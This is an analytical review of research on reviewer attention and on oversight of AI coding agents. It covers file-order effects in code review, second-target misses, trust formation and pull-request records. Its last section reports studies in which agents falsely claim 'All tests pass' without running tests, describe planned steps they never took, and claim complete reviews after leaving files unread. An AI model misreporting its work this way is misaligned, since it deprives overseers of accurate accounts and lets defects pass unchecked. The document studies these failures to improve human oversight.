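The mismatch between participants' performance and their own reports is less clear than it looks. Detection of the corner-case defect fell by 25 percentage points, so position may have changed the outcome for only about a quarter of the participants. The rest would have found the defect in both places or missed it in both, and they would be right to say that position made no difference to them. The 73% denial rate is roughly what we would expect if every participant had judged this correctly. We can't tell from the data whether the participants who denied an effect were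 the ones who were unaffected.

### Why reviewers missed the last defect

One possible explanation is the fading attention that Anderson proposed for lists of adjectives. Another is that working memory, which holds a small amount of information during a task, may be full of details from earlier files by the time a reviewer reaches the last one. Fregnan and colleagues discuss both explanations but did not test them.

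Memory looks like the weaker explanation. In Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli's *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, an experiment with 50 participants, people with more working memory were better at finding defects that involve several separate pieces of code. According to Fregnan and colleagues, the link was only weak for other defects, and both defects in their own study were contained within a single function. Fading attention fits the shorter time reviewers spent on the last file, but so would reviewers deciding that they had reviewed for long enough.

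Reviewers also don't always read files in the displayed order. Bacchelli (2022), summarising earlier research, reports that reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves between files went to the next one on the list. If many participants in the experiment also read out of order, reading a file last could have a larger effect than listing it last.

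A third possibility is that reviewers who found one defect relaxed and stopped looking. Fregnan and colleagues rejected this, partly because about as many people found both defects (26) as found only the corner case (26) or only the missing break (24). They also tested whether finding one defect led people to find the other, and the result was not significant (p = 0.888).

That test was probably weaker than it sounds. Comparing the two versions by how many people found one defect and how many found both (28 and 15 in one version, 22 and 11 in the other) gives the same p-value. This comparison shows that swapping the files barely changed the share of successful reviewers who found both defects, but it does not show whether finding the first defect made anyone stop.

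The published counts allow a more direct check of whether finding a defect makes people stop looking. If it did, people who found the first defect should have been less likely to find the last one. Of the 60 people who found whichever defect came first, 26 (43%) also found the last, compared with 16 (35%) of the 46 who missed the first. But careful reviewers are more likely to find any defect, which could hide a real tendency to stop early. Giving some reviewers the last defect on its own would avoid this problem, but Fregnan and colleagues did not do this.

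A related experiment by Spadini and colleagues tested what happens when somebody else has already pointed out a bug. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports that 85 participants, 57 of them practitioners, reviewed code with or without an existing comment. The comment reminded people of a kind of bug they would not usually look for, and it did not make them overlook other kinds. A warning from an automated monitor might work similarly, although reading about a problem may not give a reviewer the same feeling of being done as finding one herself.

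### Missing the second target

Radiologists have worried since the 1960s that finding one abnormality in an image makes them more likely to miss another. They called this "satisfaction of search". Cognitive scientists now prefer "subsequent search misses", which leaves the cause open. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) report in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* that such misses account for up to a third of certain kinds of radiological reading error. The usual experiment measures how often people find the same abnormality with and without another one in the image, a control that the code review study lacked.

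For *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) hid faint faces in photographs of forests. Some images had an easy face, some a hard one, some both and some neither. The 60 participants, who had no radiology training, found 58.3% of the hard faces that appeared alone, but 48.1% of the same faces in the same scenes when an easy one was also present. Among 18 radiologists recruited at a congress, the figures were 68.5% and 50.0%. The radiologists were better at finding hard faces, but their detection rate fell further when an easy one was present. The group is too small to conclude that radiologists are more prone to the effect.

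Measurements of this effect can exaggerate it. To study what happens after someone finds the easy face, researchers often keep only the images in which that person found the easy face first or found nothing else. This excludes the images in which the person found the hard face first, so the remaining hard faces are harder to find than average. Detection would look worse even if finding one face had no effect on finding another.

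Hollingworth and colleagues used a correction that gives the rate to expect if there were no such effect:

expected rate = (p × q) / (p × q + 1 − p)

Here p is the detection rate for hard faces on their own, and q is the share of double finds in which the easy face came first. With p = 0.583 and q of about 0.88, the result is roughly 0.55. They calculated a rate of 55.4% themselves but observed 46.2%, so a real loss remained after the correction.

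Some of the effect came from participants stopping their search early. When they missed a hard face, they gave up after an average of 16.5 seconds if it was alone in the image, but after 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy face, not counting the time they spent reporting the easy face. Participants who searched longer after a first find also tended to show a smaller effect, although the correlation was modest (r = −0.32).

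Earlier evidence for early stopping was mixed. In a 1991 experiment by Berbaum and colleagues, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, but missed more abnormalities. Hollingworth and colleagues point out that total reading time includes time spent examining the first find, so it can hide a shorter search afterwards. A later study of chest CT scans supports their point. When the researchers added an obvious nodule, radiologists spent 9 seconds longer on the part of the scan that contained it and 12 seconds less on the rest.

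Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, because people often look straight at the second target and still miss it. In one X-ray study that Adamo and colleagues review, radiologists' eyes had landed on about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Finding one target may lead people to look for similar ones. In simulated baggage screening, people missed fewer second items when the two were alike. The first target may also still occupy attention and memory, since people missed the second less often when the first disappeared from the screen once found.

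This research allows a rough estimate of how much second-target misses could have contributed to the code review result. Of the reviewers who had the missing-break defect first, 52% found it. If finding it lowered their detection of the next defect by 10 to 18 percentage points, as in the forest images, detection of the corner-case defect would fall by about 5 to 10 points across the whole group. The observed gap between first and last place was 25 points. The effect may differ in code, but even one as large as in the forest images would leave most of the gap to other causes, such as fading attention.

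Such misses seem likely in transcripts, because agents make many visible but harmless mistakes. A reviewer who notes a mistyped command at step 12 may feel that she has done her job before she reaches the false test result at step 140. An interface could let her hide each problem after recording it, which would imitate the disappearing targets. It is less clear that highlighting would help. Adamo and colleagues describe one study in which computer-generated marks on suspicious areas did not reduce second-target misses, and another in which a contrast dye increased them, possibly by drawing attention away from the rest of the image.

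### AI errors at the start or end of a series

A reviewer who checks many outputs in a row also forms an opinion of the system, and that opinion may depend on when the errors appear. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested this in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*. Participants believed an AI was identifying insects and spiders in photographs, but an entomologist had written the labels and marked the part of each photograph that she would use to identify the animal.

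Everyone saw the same 40 images, 19 with a correct label and 21 with a wrong one. Some participants saw all the correct labels first and others saw all the wrong ones first. After every five images, they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. The analysis covered 111 people, about half of whom had at least a year of university courses in entomology.

Order made no significant difference to the novices, who trusted the system in both conditions and overestimated its accuracy. Many of them probably couldn't tell that the labels were wrong, so early errors didn't give them a bad first impression. Trained participants trusted the system significantly less on average when the errors came first. If their trust had depended only on the most recent labels, its average should have been similar in both orders.

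Trained participants who saw correct labels first started with high trust and lost it as errors appeared. Those who saw errors first started with low trust, and it stayed fairly low. One of them noticed that the system had improved but called its earlier mistakes "too scandalous". Only 8 of the 27 people in this group reported that their trust had risen, while 11 said they had distrusted the system throughout.

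This looks like the primacy effect that Hogarth and Einhorn predicted for a long series, which the auditors rarely showed. Trained participants' final estimates of the system's accuracy also depended on order, but the effect of order on a longer trust questionnaire narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

Trust ratings matter for oversight only if they predict what people do. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from the expectation that users with high trust accept more incorrect recommendations and users with low trust reject more correct ones. It also cites earlier findings that a person's general tendency to trust does not predict reliance on AI, so experience with the particular system matters more.

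A later study by Nourani's group measured behaviour more directly. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), people who saw the system's strengths early made significantly more errors because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses early made significantly fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. This supports the idea that early failures make people check more carefully, but it is not an independent replication. An experiment by another group with current AI systems would be more informative.

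The 2020 experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its imaginary classifier was wrong more than half the time and made all its errors in one block. A reviewer of a modern agent is more likely to see a long run of good work with an occasional failure. This resembles the correct-first condition, but with far fewer errors to counter the good first impression. Nourani and colleagues suggest showing users examples of both correct and incorrect outputs at the start. A team of transcript reviewers could open each session with a few known failures, at the risk of more false alarms later.

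### Making the error larger

Placement is only one reason reviewers catch some errors and miss others, and error size is a useful comparison. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) planted errors of different sizes in the output of an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing.

Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. In a second round, they saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their original scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with numbers at least two points away. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some scores had been changed. The researchers discarded eight planted errors that failed a validity check, leaving 26.

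Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught if the expert rated their agreement 1 or 2 on a five-point scale. Experts caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They objected to 10% of the scores that the AI got right.

The odds ratio between four-point and two-point errors is about 3.0. Moving the corner-case defect from last place to first gave an odds ratio of 2.75, so placement made about as much difference in one experiment as doubling the size of the error did in the other. The comparison is loose, partly because Dong and colleagues' small and large errors concerned different videos and qualities, and some may have been easier to check for reasons unrelated to size.

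The experts failed to object to 45% of four-point errors, even though they had already scored the same videos themselves. A four-point error is the largest the scale allows, a 5 in place of a 1 or the reverse. The experts may have let these errors through partly because they disagreed with one another. Their agreement in the first round was only 0.38 on a measure where 1 is perfect, so a planted score may sometimes have matched an expert's own opinion.

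The experts gave both an agreement rating and a final score, so the study can separate noticing an error from acting on it. They revised their own scores in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of cases where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised bad outputs without changing their own scores.

An expert who has scored a video 4 and then sees the AI give it a 1 has no reason to change her score if she thinks the AI is wrong, so an unchanged score should not be read as a failure to act. The harmful response would be to move towards the false score. Only 17% of the revisions on planted errors did so, or roughly 11 of 312 ratings. Experts let more than half of the planted errors pass without objection, but their own earlier scores limited the damage.

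Most people who review an agent's work have no such earlier answer to return to. They see the agent's code or report before deciding whether to accept it, so an error they don't object to usually stays in the work. Asking reviewers for an independent judgement before showing them the AI's answer might help, but the study can't establish that because no group saw the AI's scores from the start.

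## Records of code review: file position, comments and later bugs

Programmers who want to change a shared project usually submit a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to one or more files. Reviewers comment on particular lines and either approve the request or ask for more work. GitHub and similar tools store every step, so researchers can check whether the position effect from the 106-person experiment also appears in ordinary work.

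Most tools list changed files alphabetically by path, which is the folder name plus the file name. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a change to src/auth/login.js, core/utils.js and src/ui/button.js, where the reviewer sees core/utils.js first even if that edit is trivial. Alphabetical order is predictable and easy to program, but it doesn't depend on how much each file needs checking. Years of pull requests therefore form a large natural experiment on the effect of position, though an imperfect one because file names aren't random. Test files, for instance, tend to come late in the alphabet.

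### Earlier files get more comments

Fregnan and colleagues collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. About 12% of them (26,685) had at least one review comment from a person. Later files tended to get fewer comments, but with many exceptions. The rank correlation between a file's position and its number of comments was −0.203, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship.

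Review often takes several rounds, and comments in one round change the code that reviewers see in the next. Fregnan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the code as first submitted and found a weaker correlation of −0.152.

They also removed comments by bots and counted only the first comment in each discussion, since one argument can produce dozens of replies. Their regression model accounted for the number of lines added and deleted, whether the file was a test, and how many people commented on the pull request. Even with these adjustments, the model's coefficients imply that in a pull request with five files, the odds of getting any comment are about 24% lower for the last file than for the first.

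*Impact of number of files on number of review comments*, a post on the blog Shape of Code, reanalysed the same data and found a steeper decline, with 16% fewer comments for each successive file. At that rate, the fifth file gets about half as many comments as the first. The two models use different selections of pull requests and measure position differently, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

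Later files may get fewer comments even if reviewers read them just as carefully. A reviewer who sees the same fault in four files may comment only on the first and ask the author to fix the rest. Fregnan and colleagues found such comments in eight of the 100 pull requests they checked, which is probably too few to explain the whole pattern.

### Putting the largest changes first

The pattern also appears in commercial software. Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, collected 51,566 code reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a program for writing code. They excluded reviews with only one changed file or no comments on the changed files, which left 9,475. These reviews had an average of 14.8 changed files, and reviewers commented on an average of 1.7 of them. The correlation between position and comments was −0.121,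 weaker than in the open-source projects.

They then tested whether another order would have put the commented files nearer the top. For each review, an order scored 1 if the first commented file was at the top of the list, 1/2 if it was second, 1/3 if it was third, and so on. Random order averaged 0.49, alphabetical order 0.54, and an order with the largest changes first 0.56. Putting the largest changes first made a clearer difference for Kotlin files (0.45 to 0.54) but a negligible one for Java files. The gain was also negligible for files that reviewers had overlooked in the first round, where a better order would be most useful, although only 235 reviews had such files.

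Nobody had reviewed the code in these other orders. The comments came from people who saw an alphabetical list, which gives alphabetical order an advantage, as Bagirov and colleagues point out. But the comparison also favours putting large changes first. A file with 300 changed lines offers more to comment on than a file with three, so this order would score well even if it did nothing to help reviewers find bugs.

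Olewicki and colleagues tested the effect of file order more directly in an experiment with 29 expert reviewers, described in *Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025). The interface first listed the files that a model predicted would need comments or revision. Reviewers wrote 23% more comments than with the usual order and were somewhat better at picking out the files that needed attention.

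### Many reviewers leave the listed order

Bouraffa and colleagues examined 23,241 pull requests from 100 Java and Python projects, using comment times to reconstruct the order in which reviewers worked through the files. In 44.6% of the pull requests, the reviewer went back up the file list at least once to leave a comment. Some had started with the largest change, and others with the tests or the files most similar to the pull request's description, but none of these strategies accounted for most of the departures from the listed order.

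Out-of-order reviews were more likely to start with the first commented file in the default order when more files had comments. Among those with comments on three files, 77% started elsewhere, compared with 49% of those with comments on ten. Bouraffa and colleagues suggest that reviewers fall back on the alphabetical list when a change is too big for a strategy of their own. If so, the default order has the most influence on reviews of the largest changes, where the last file is furthest from the first.

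Out-of-order reviewers also commented on slightly more of the files, 42.1% on average compared with 39.0% for in-order reviewers. Someone who comments on eight files has many more chances to go back up the list than someone who comments on two, so thorough reviews are more likely to count as out of order. The difference therefore doesn't show that working out of order makes people more thorough.

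Rahman, Codabux and Roy surveyed 1,355 developers for *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026). About 42% said they reviewed files in alphabetical order, while the rest used another order, such as starting with the most important files. Only 10.2% of those asked for an opinion (109 of 1,069) considered alphabetical order optimal. Another 35.9% were neutral, often because the order is at least predictable. One critic wrote, "By the time I reach the bottom, I'm tired".

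The survey also asked developers whether file order had ever affected their ability to detect bugs. Only about 8% answered "yes". The headline figure of 63.9% who were concerned or unsure also includes those who answered "maybe". Most developers dislike the order, but few can say that it has made them miss a bug. This is unsurprising, since reviewers who overlook a bug seldom learn why.

### Do later files have more bugs?

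Rahman and colleagues followed files after their review to find out whether a file's position affects software quality. They began with 939,011 merged pull requests (those whose changes had entered the shared code) from 182 open-source projects in five programming languages. Of these, 330,343 had at least one reviewer and changed more than one file. They contained 756,814 instances of a file that a later pull request changed again.

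The researchers looked for latent bugs, which reviewers miss and somebody fixes later. Suppose pull request 10 changes a file and the next pull request to change it is number 33. If number 33 changes the file in a commit (a saved set of edits) whose message contains a word such as "bug", "fix", "error" or "crash", the researchers count the file as having had a latent bug in pull request 10. They also record the file's position in the list of files for pull request 10.

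By this measure, 56.7% of files in position 1 had a latent bug, compared with 61.5% in position 30, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.22. Across all files, those with a latent bug had an average position of 8.95, and the others 8.58. Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.044, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. The difference was statistically significant, but almost any difference would be with three quarters of a million files.

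Even this small rise may not be due to position. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, and large pull requests may differ in other ways. In pull requests with more than 20 files, the rate of latent bugs was above 59% across all positions. Position 30 is therefore at most about 2.5 points above the average for large pull requests, rather than 4.8. A fairer analysis would compare early and late files in pull requests of the same size.

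The bug rate was over 60% for pull requests with two or three files, fell to 35.1% for those with ten, and rose again for the largest. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones overload them. That could be true, but such a deep dip at ten files might also come from a few unusual projects.

Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%, so nine additional files would multiply those odds by 0.913⁹, or about 0.44. For example, a file with a 30% chance of a comment in a two-file pull request would have about a 16% chance in an eleven-file one. The reduction depends on the number of files and applies equally to every file, whatever its position in the list.

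### What the bug label misses

A later fix is weak evidence that a reviewer missed something. The bug may be older than the pull request under study, or a new requirement may have made correct code wrong. Two evaluators checked whether 384 commits fixed bugs and agreed with at least 96% of the labels, but they didn't check whether the bugs had been there for the earlier reviewer to find.

The method also leaves out any file that no later pull request changed, and many of those files may have been fine. The high base rate of 57.5% therefore mostly reflects how often developers return to a file to fix something, and doesn't mean that more than half of reviewed files contain a missed bug.

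Alphabetical order is also a problem because it tends to put test files late in the list. Programmers who fix a bug often add a test in the same commit, and that change would count as a "latent bug" in the test file even if nothing was wrong with the file. The bug rate could therefore rise with position without any lapse of attention. Rahman and colleagues got similar results when they kept only program code, but they selected it by file extension, which would not exclude Java tests because they have the same extension as other Java files.

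Rahman and colleagues note that files near the top may more often be shared components, which change frequently and break more often. They did not control for each file's complexity or how often it changed, so the true effect of position could be larger or smaller than the one they measured.

### Why comments fall more than bugs rise

| Records | What position was compared with | Rank correlation |
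|---|---|---|
| Fregnan and colleagues, whole review | Number of comments | −0.203 |
| Fregnan and colleagues, code as first submitted | Number of comments | −0.152 |
| Bagirov and colleagues | Number of comments | −0.121 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Later bug fix | 0.018 |

This is partly because most comments don't prevent a bug. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 31% of people's comments on human-written code were about understanding it, such as questions about what the code was meant to do. Others are about naming or style. A tired reviewer could stop asking questions by the tenth file and still catch a serious fault there. A lack of comments is also ambiguous, because a reviewer may read a file carefully and find nothing to say.

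Files that later needed a fix had received more comments, and their odds of having received at least one were 17% higher after accounting for the size of the pull request. Rahman and colleagues call this an attention-effectiveness gap. Difficult code probably gets more comments and has more bugs, so the result doesn't mean that comments are useless, but a count of comments can't measure how many bugs review prevented.

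A large effect of position on detection could also produce only a small difference in the share of files labelled "latent bug". Suppose that 5% of files contain a bug that a careful reviewer could catch, and that moving a file from first to last reduces detection from 61% to 36%, as it did for the harder defect in the experiment. Reviewers would miss a bug in about 2.0% of first files and 3.2% of last files. If more than half of all files get the label for unrelated reasons, the labelled share would rise only from 56.7% of first files to about 57.3% of last files.

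So even a large effect on detection would barely show in these records. Such an effect could produce the full rise to 61.5% only if more than a third of all files contained a catchable bug, which seems implausible. Some of the rise therefore probably comes from pull request size, test files or other differences between early and late files. The mined bug data are compatible with the experiment but add little support for its findings. The comment data are better evidence that reviewers treat late files differently.

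### When an AI agent wrote the code

AI agents now submit their own pull requests, and people often don't review them. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests. Of those with a review, 59% had been reviewed only by other AI agents and 10% only by people. The rest were reviewed by both, so a person took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

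The contrast with human-written code is smaller within the same projects, where people took part in reviewing about 30% of AI-written and 31% of human-written pull requests. But about 26% of people's comments on the AI-written code were instructions to a coding agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on the human-written code. Counting human comments would therefore overstate how much evaluation the AI-written code received.

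Researchers disagree about whether oversight is weakening. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of accepted AI-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same share as for human-written ones. They warn that such trends depend on definitions. For example, whether AI-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as the reviewer or the author.

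*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed individual reviewers instead, so position here means a pull request's place in one person's history of reviewing AI code. The 400 repeat reviewers approved 30.1% of the time in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

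Yu and colleagues think reviewers were checking less carefully out of habit. But they had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during 2025, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found that approvals rose with experience, but it did not find the shift towards lower-effort wording in comments that the habit explanation predicted.

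Measures of reviewers' effort conflict too. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that four of five agents received more comments on average than human authors, while *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that 98.2% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex had no comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' finding that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in leading open-source AI projects, human review comments per line fell as the volume of code grew. Comments per pull request can rise while comments per line fall if pull requests are getting longer.

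These studies count reviews and comments for whole pull requests, so they don't show whether a file's position matters more when an agent wrote the code. The finding about length may be the most relevant to agents' work, because an agent can produce a long change as easily as a short one. If comments become sparser in longer changes, as they did in Rahman and colleagues' records, a reviewer could write more comments in total and still leave most files without one.

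Similar records of transcript reviews would be harder to interpret. The alphabetical order of files is at least partly arbitrary, but an error's position in a transcript affects what it proves, as in the billing example. Many transcript reviewers may also leave only a verdict, with no comments to count. A log of which steps each reviewer opened, and for how long, would show more about where their attention went.

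## What AI agents' own reports leave out

If an agent leaves a problem out of its report, the reader can find it only by opening the transcript or testing the work, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seldom looked at the transcript closely. A pull request, by contrast, lists its files, so a programmer who runs out of attention before the last one can still see that it is there.

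Four studies from September to November 2026 measured what coding agents leave out or misstate. They counted different things (actions, facts, unread files and false claims), so their headline figures can't be compared directly.

### How much of the log a report covers

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, draws on 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real developers' work with coding agents. A language model broke each report into claims, and each claim could match at most one action in the log. Omission is the share of actions that no claim matched:

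omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

If an agent takes 50 actions and refers to 5 of them, omission is 0.90. The average over 5,115 sessions was 0.906, so agents referred to about one in eleven of their actions.

Recoverability is how well a reader could rebuild the log from the report alone. A language model read only the report and listed the types of action the report implied, such as reading a file or running a command. The researchers scored each list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were in the log with the share of the log that the list covered. The average score was 0.202, where 1 is a perfect list.

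Both figures mostly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. A report with four claims can refer to at most 4 of 59 actions, or 6.8%, and the median report referred to 5.1%. A list of four correct actions would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13, and the median score was 0.14. A report that covered every action would be as long as the log, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge. Many of those actions are probably routine, and readers lose nothing when a report omits them.

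Omission barely depended on how the session went. It was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, after accounting for session length and the number of claims. This difference was statistically significant, although the paper's abstract describes omission as independent of later correction. Because nearly all reports leave a lot out, a reader can't treat a report that does so as a warning sign.

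The language model used to match agents' claims to logged actions often disagreed with the researchers. Simple rules could match claims that named a file or command, but the model had to judge the rest, about 53%. The researchers checked 99 of these against the log themselves and found a supporting action for 36%, while the model had found one for 67%. Cohen's kappa was only 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support. They kept the omission figure because a lenient model counts too many actions as reported, which makes omission look smaller than it is.

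One claim that failed the hand check was "All tests pass." The agent had searched the test files but never run them. This is almost the same false claim as in the billing example, but from a real session.

### Drifting back to the plan

Agents often announce a plan before they start, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports resemble the plan more than the work. For each of 2,327 sessions, they wrote the plan, the log and the report as sequences of action types. They found the longest sequence that the report shares with the plan, in the same order, and divided its length by the report's. They did the same for the report and the log, then subtracted the log figure from the plan figure.

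Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports all three steps. The report shares 3/3 of its steps with the plan and 2/3 with the log, so the index is +0.33 (3/3 − 2/3). A positive index means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

The index had a median of zero and was positive in 38.7% of sessions. It rose as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55). The researchers conclude that agents describe what they did when they have followed the plan, but that their accounts shift towards the plan when they haven't.

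Part of that correlation follows from the formulas. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the index can't be above zero. It can become positive only when the agent departs from the plan. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but this doesn't remove the constraint. Scoring each plan and log against a report from an unrelated session would show how much of the correlation arises this way. Some agents clearly report planned steps they never took, but the evidence for a general drift is weaker than the correlation of 0.55 suggests.

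### Questions a report can answer

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, counted facts instead of actions. Their agents worked on 37 faults in open-source Python software and reported after each of four stages: investigating, fixing, testing and assessing the remaining risk. A language model searched the full record for facts such as failed attempts, decisions and risks, and turned them into 4,799 questions with reference answers. The same model tried to answer the questions from different parts of the record. A separate grading step gave full, half or no credit.

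| What the model read | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record without the agent's reasoning | 89.0% |
| The full record | 92.7% |

The agents themselves scored 93.6% when asked directly, so users could have gotten the information by asking. But a user who doesn't know about a problem has little reason to ask about it.

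The terminal text was about four times as long as the reports, and reading it closed roughly half of the 40.7-point gap. Terminals collapse or cut off long outputs by default, which probably explains much of the remaining gap. The agent's private reasoning added only 3.7 points, so for questions like these, seeing the complete outputs would help a reviewer much more.

These scores come from a model that received all the text in each row. Xu and colleagues did not test human supervisors. A person would skim 25,000 characters of terminal text and probably score below 73.6%, though a developer who knows the software could work out some things the agent never wrote down.

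Even for the 30 fixes that passed tests the agents couldn't see, the final gap between the reports and the full record was 34.8 points, although the user had just asked for an assessment of the remaining risk. The gap also affected questions that models judged important to a supervisor. On the 125 questions that two models both chose as important, the score was 55.3% from the reports and 91.4% from the full record.

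One model, HY4-preview, carried out most of the main measurement, which could have skewed the questions towards details that it can easily extract. When a DeepSeek model repeated every step on the same sessions, the gap was almost the same, at 39.8 points. The 37 tasks were also easier than the full set of 76, on which the gap was 43.8 points.

The short length of the reports explains only part of the loss. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same total length, scores rose by about 8 points. Agents could therefore use the same space better, but nobody has shown that reports of that length could close most of the gap.

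### Mentioned, but too thinly

Two people examined 195 of the lost facts to see why the reports had failed to convey them. By their estimates, 55% or 59% of the loss came from facts the agent had mentioned in too little detail, and 42% or 34% from facts it hadn't mentioned at all.

In one case, an agent working on Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, was checking which settings Django passes to psql, a command-line program for databases. It wrote two scripts. One stood in for psql and printed the settings it received, and the other started Django's database shell with and without a password. The agent reported that it had used a fake psql for an end-to-end test and had checked which settings psql inherited, but it gave no details of the two scripts. When asked which scripts the agent had created and what each did, the model answered correctly all three times from the full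 record and answered "unknown" all three times from the reports.

A supervisor could reasonably approve the fix without knowing the scripts' names, but might not be able to tell whether the agent had tested the case with no password.

Xu and colleagues then tried to repair 99 thin mentions. Adding another mention of the event changed the score by −0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is no detectable effect. The reports already mentioned these events, so a second mention added no information. Adding evidence from the record instead gave a score 0.189 higher than adding a mention. That figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the evidence with the reference answers in front of them, while an agent doesn't know which questions its reader will have.

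Mentions may be more useful to people than this result suggests. The model had to answer from the report alone, but a person who reads about a fake psql can open the transcript and search for "psql". The experiment also excluded facts that the agent had never mentioned, and for those facts even a bare mention could alert the reader.

A second Django task shows what a complete omission can look like. The agent had changed how Django checks whether a login is still valid, and the change could cause an error in the following way:

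1. A user changes her password on her phone while she is still logged in on her laptop.
2. The laptop's next request carries a code based on the old password, which no longer matches.
3. Django used to log the laptop out at this point. The new code first calls an extra method, meant for sites that have changed their secret key.
4. Some websites define their own type of user account, which may lack that method. The call then fails, and the user gets a server error (HTTP 500) instead of a normal logout.

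The agent first thought the risk was narrower, then worked out that an ordinary password change was enough to trigger it. It left this out of all its reports. The model answered correctly all three times when given the full record, but when given the reports it answered wrongly once and "unknown" twice. A reviewer reading the code might notice the missing method herself, but only if she happened to think of websites with unusual user accounts.

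Other omissions matter much less. In a task on the testing tool pytest, a command failed before any tests ran. The agent restored its files and tried again successfully. It reported only the successful run, which is probably all most supervisors would want.

Better instructions can recover more, but most of the gain requires a longer summary. Xu and colleagues added a further summary to existing reports and tested it on facts that a reader could not infer from those reports. An ordinary summary raised the score from 1.7% to 3.1%. A summary that targeted the kinds of fact that earlier reports tended to lose raised it to 60.2%, but was 3.6 times as long. The targeted version reached 11.0% when it was kept to roughly the length of the ordinary summary. Readers are also more likely to skim a longer report, so they might not benefit from all of the added detail.

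### Reviews that skipped files

A missing fact is easier to call an omission when the user has asked for it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review a set of files and state how they had scoped the review. Twelve models made 1,140 attempts across five tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. The files in each task were short enough for every model to read at once.

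The researchers used the log to determine which files an agent had read, and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose that it had left files unread. The combined share of incomplete runs with these misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

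The researchers had also planted defects in the files.

| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.4% |
| Skipped files without disclosing it | 42.0% |
| Skipped files but claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were hard to find. Such differences between tasks also make the other comparisons harder to interpret. With an admission, the reader at least knows that someone still has to check the rest. After a false claim of a full review, the reader will assume that files the agent didn't mention are fine. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 1.8% of the others, so an agent's silence about a file it hasn't read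 is almost no evidence that the file is fine.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding by using large collections of files, because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so 67.9% is not an estimate of the rate in everyday reviews. But they didn't break any tools or pressure the agents. In a further experiment with six of the models, requiring the agent to delegate work to sub-agents increased the number of complete reviews. When a review was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose it in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

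An interface could reveal this kind of omission without anyone reading the transcript. The log records which files the agent opened, so the interface could display "41 of 60 files opened" next to the agent's claim of a complete review. This count would not show whether the agent had read those files properly. In 17.8% of the runs in which the agent opened every file, it saw less than half of the lines.

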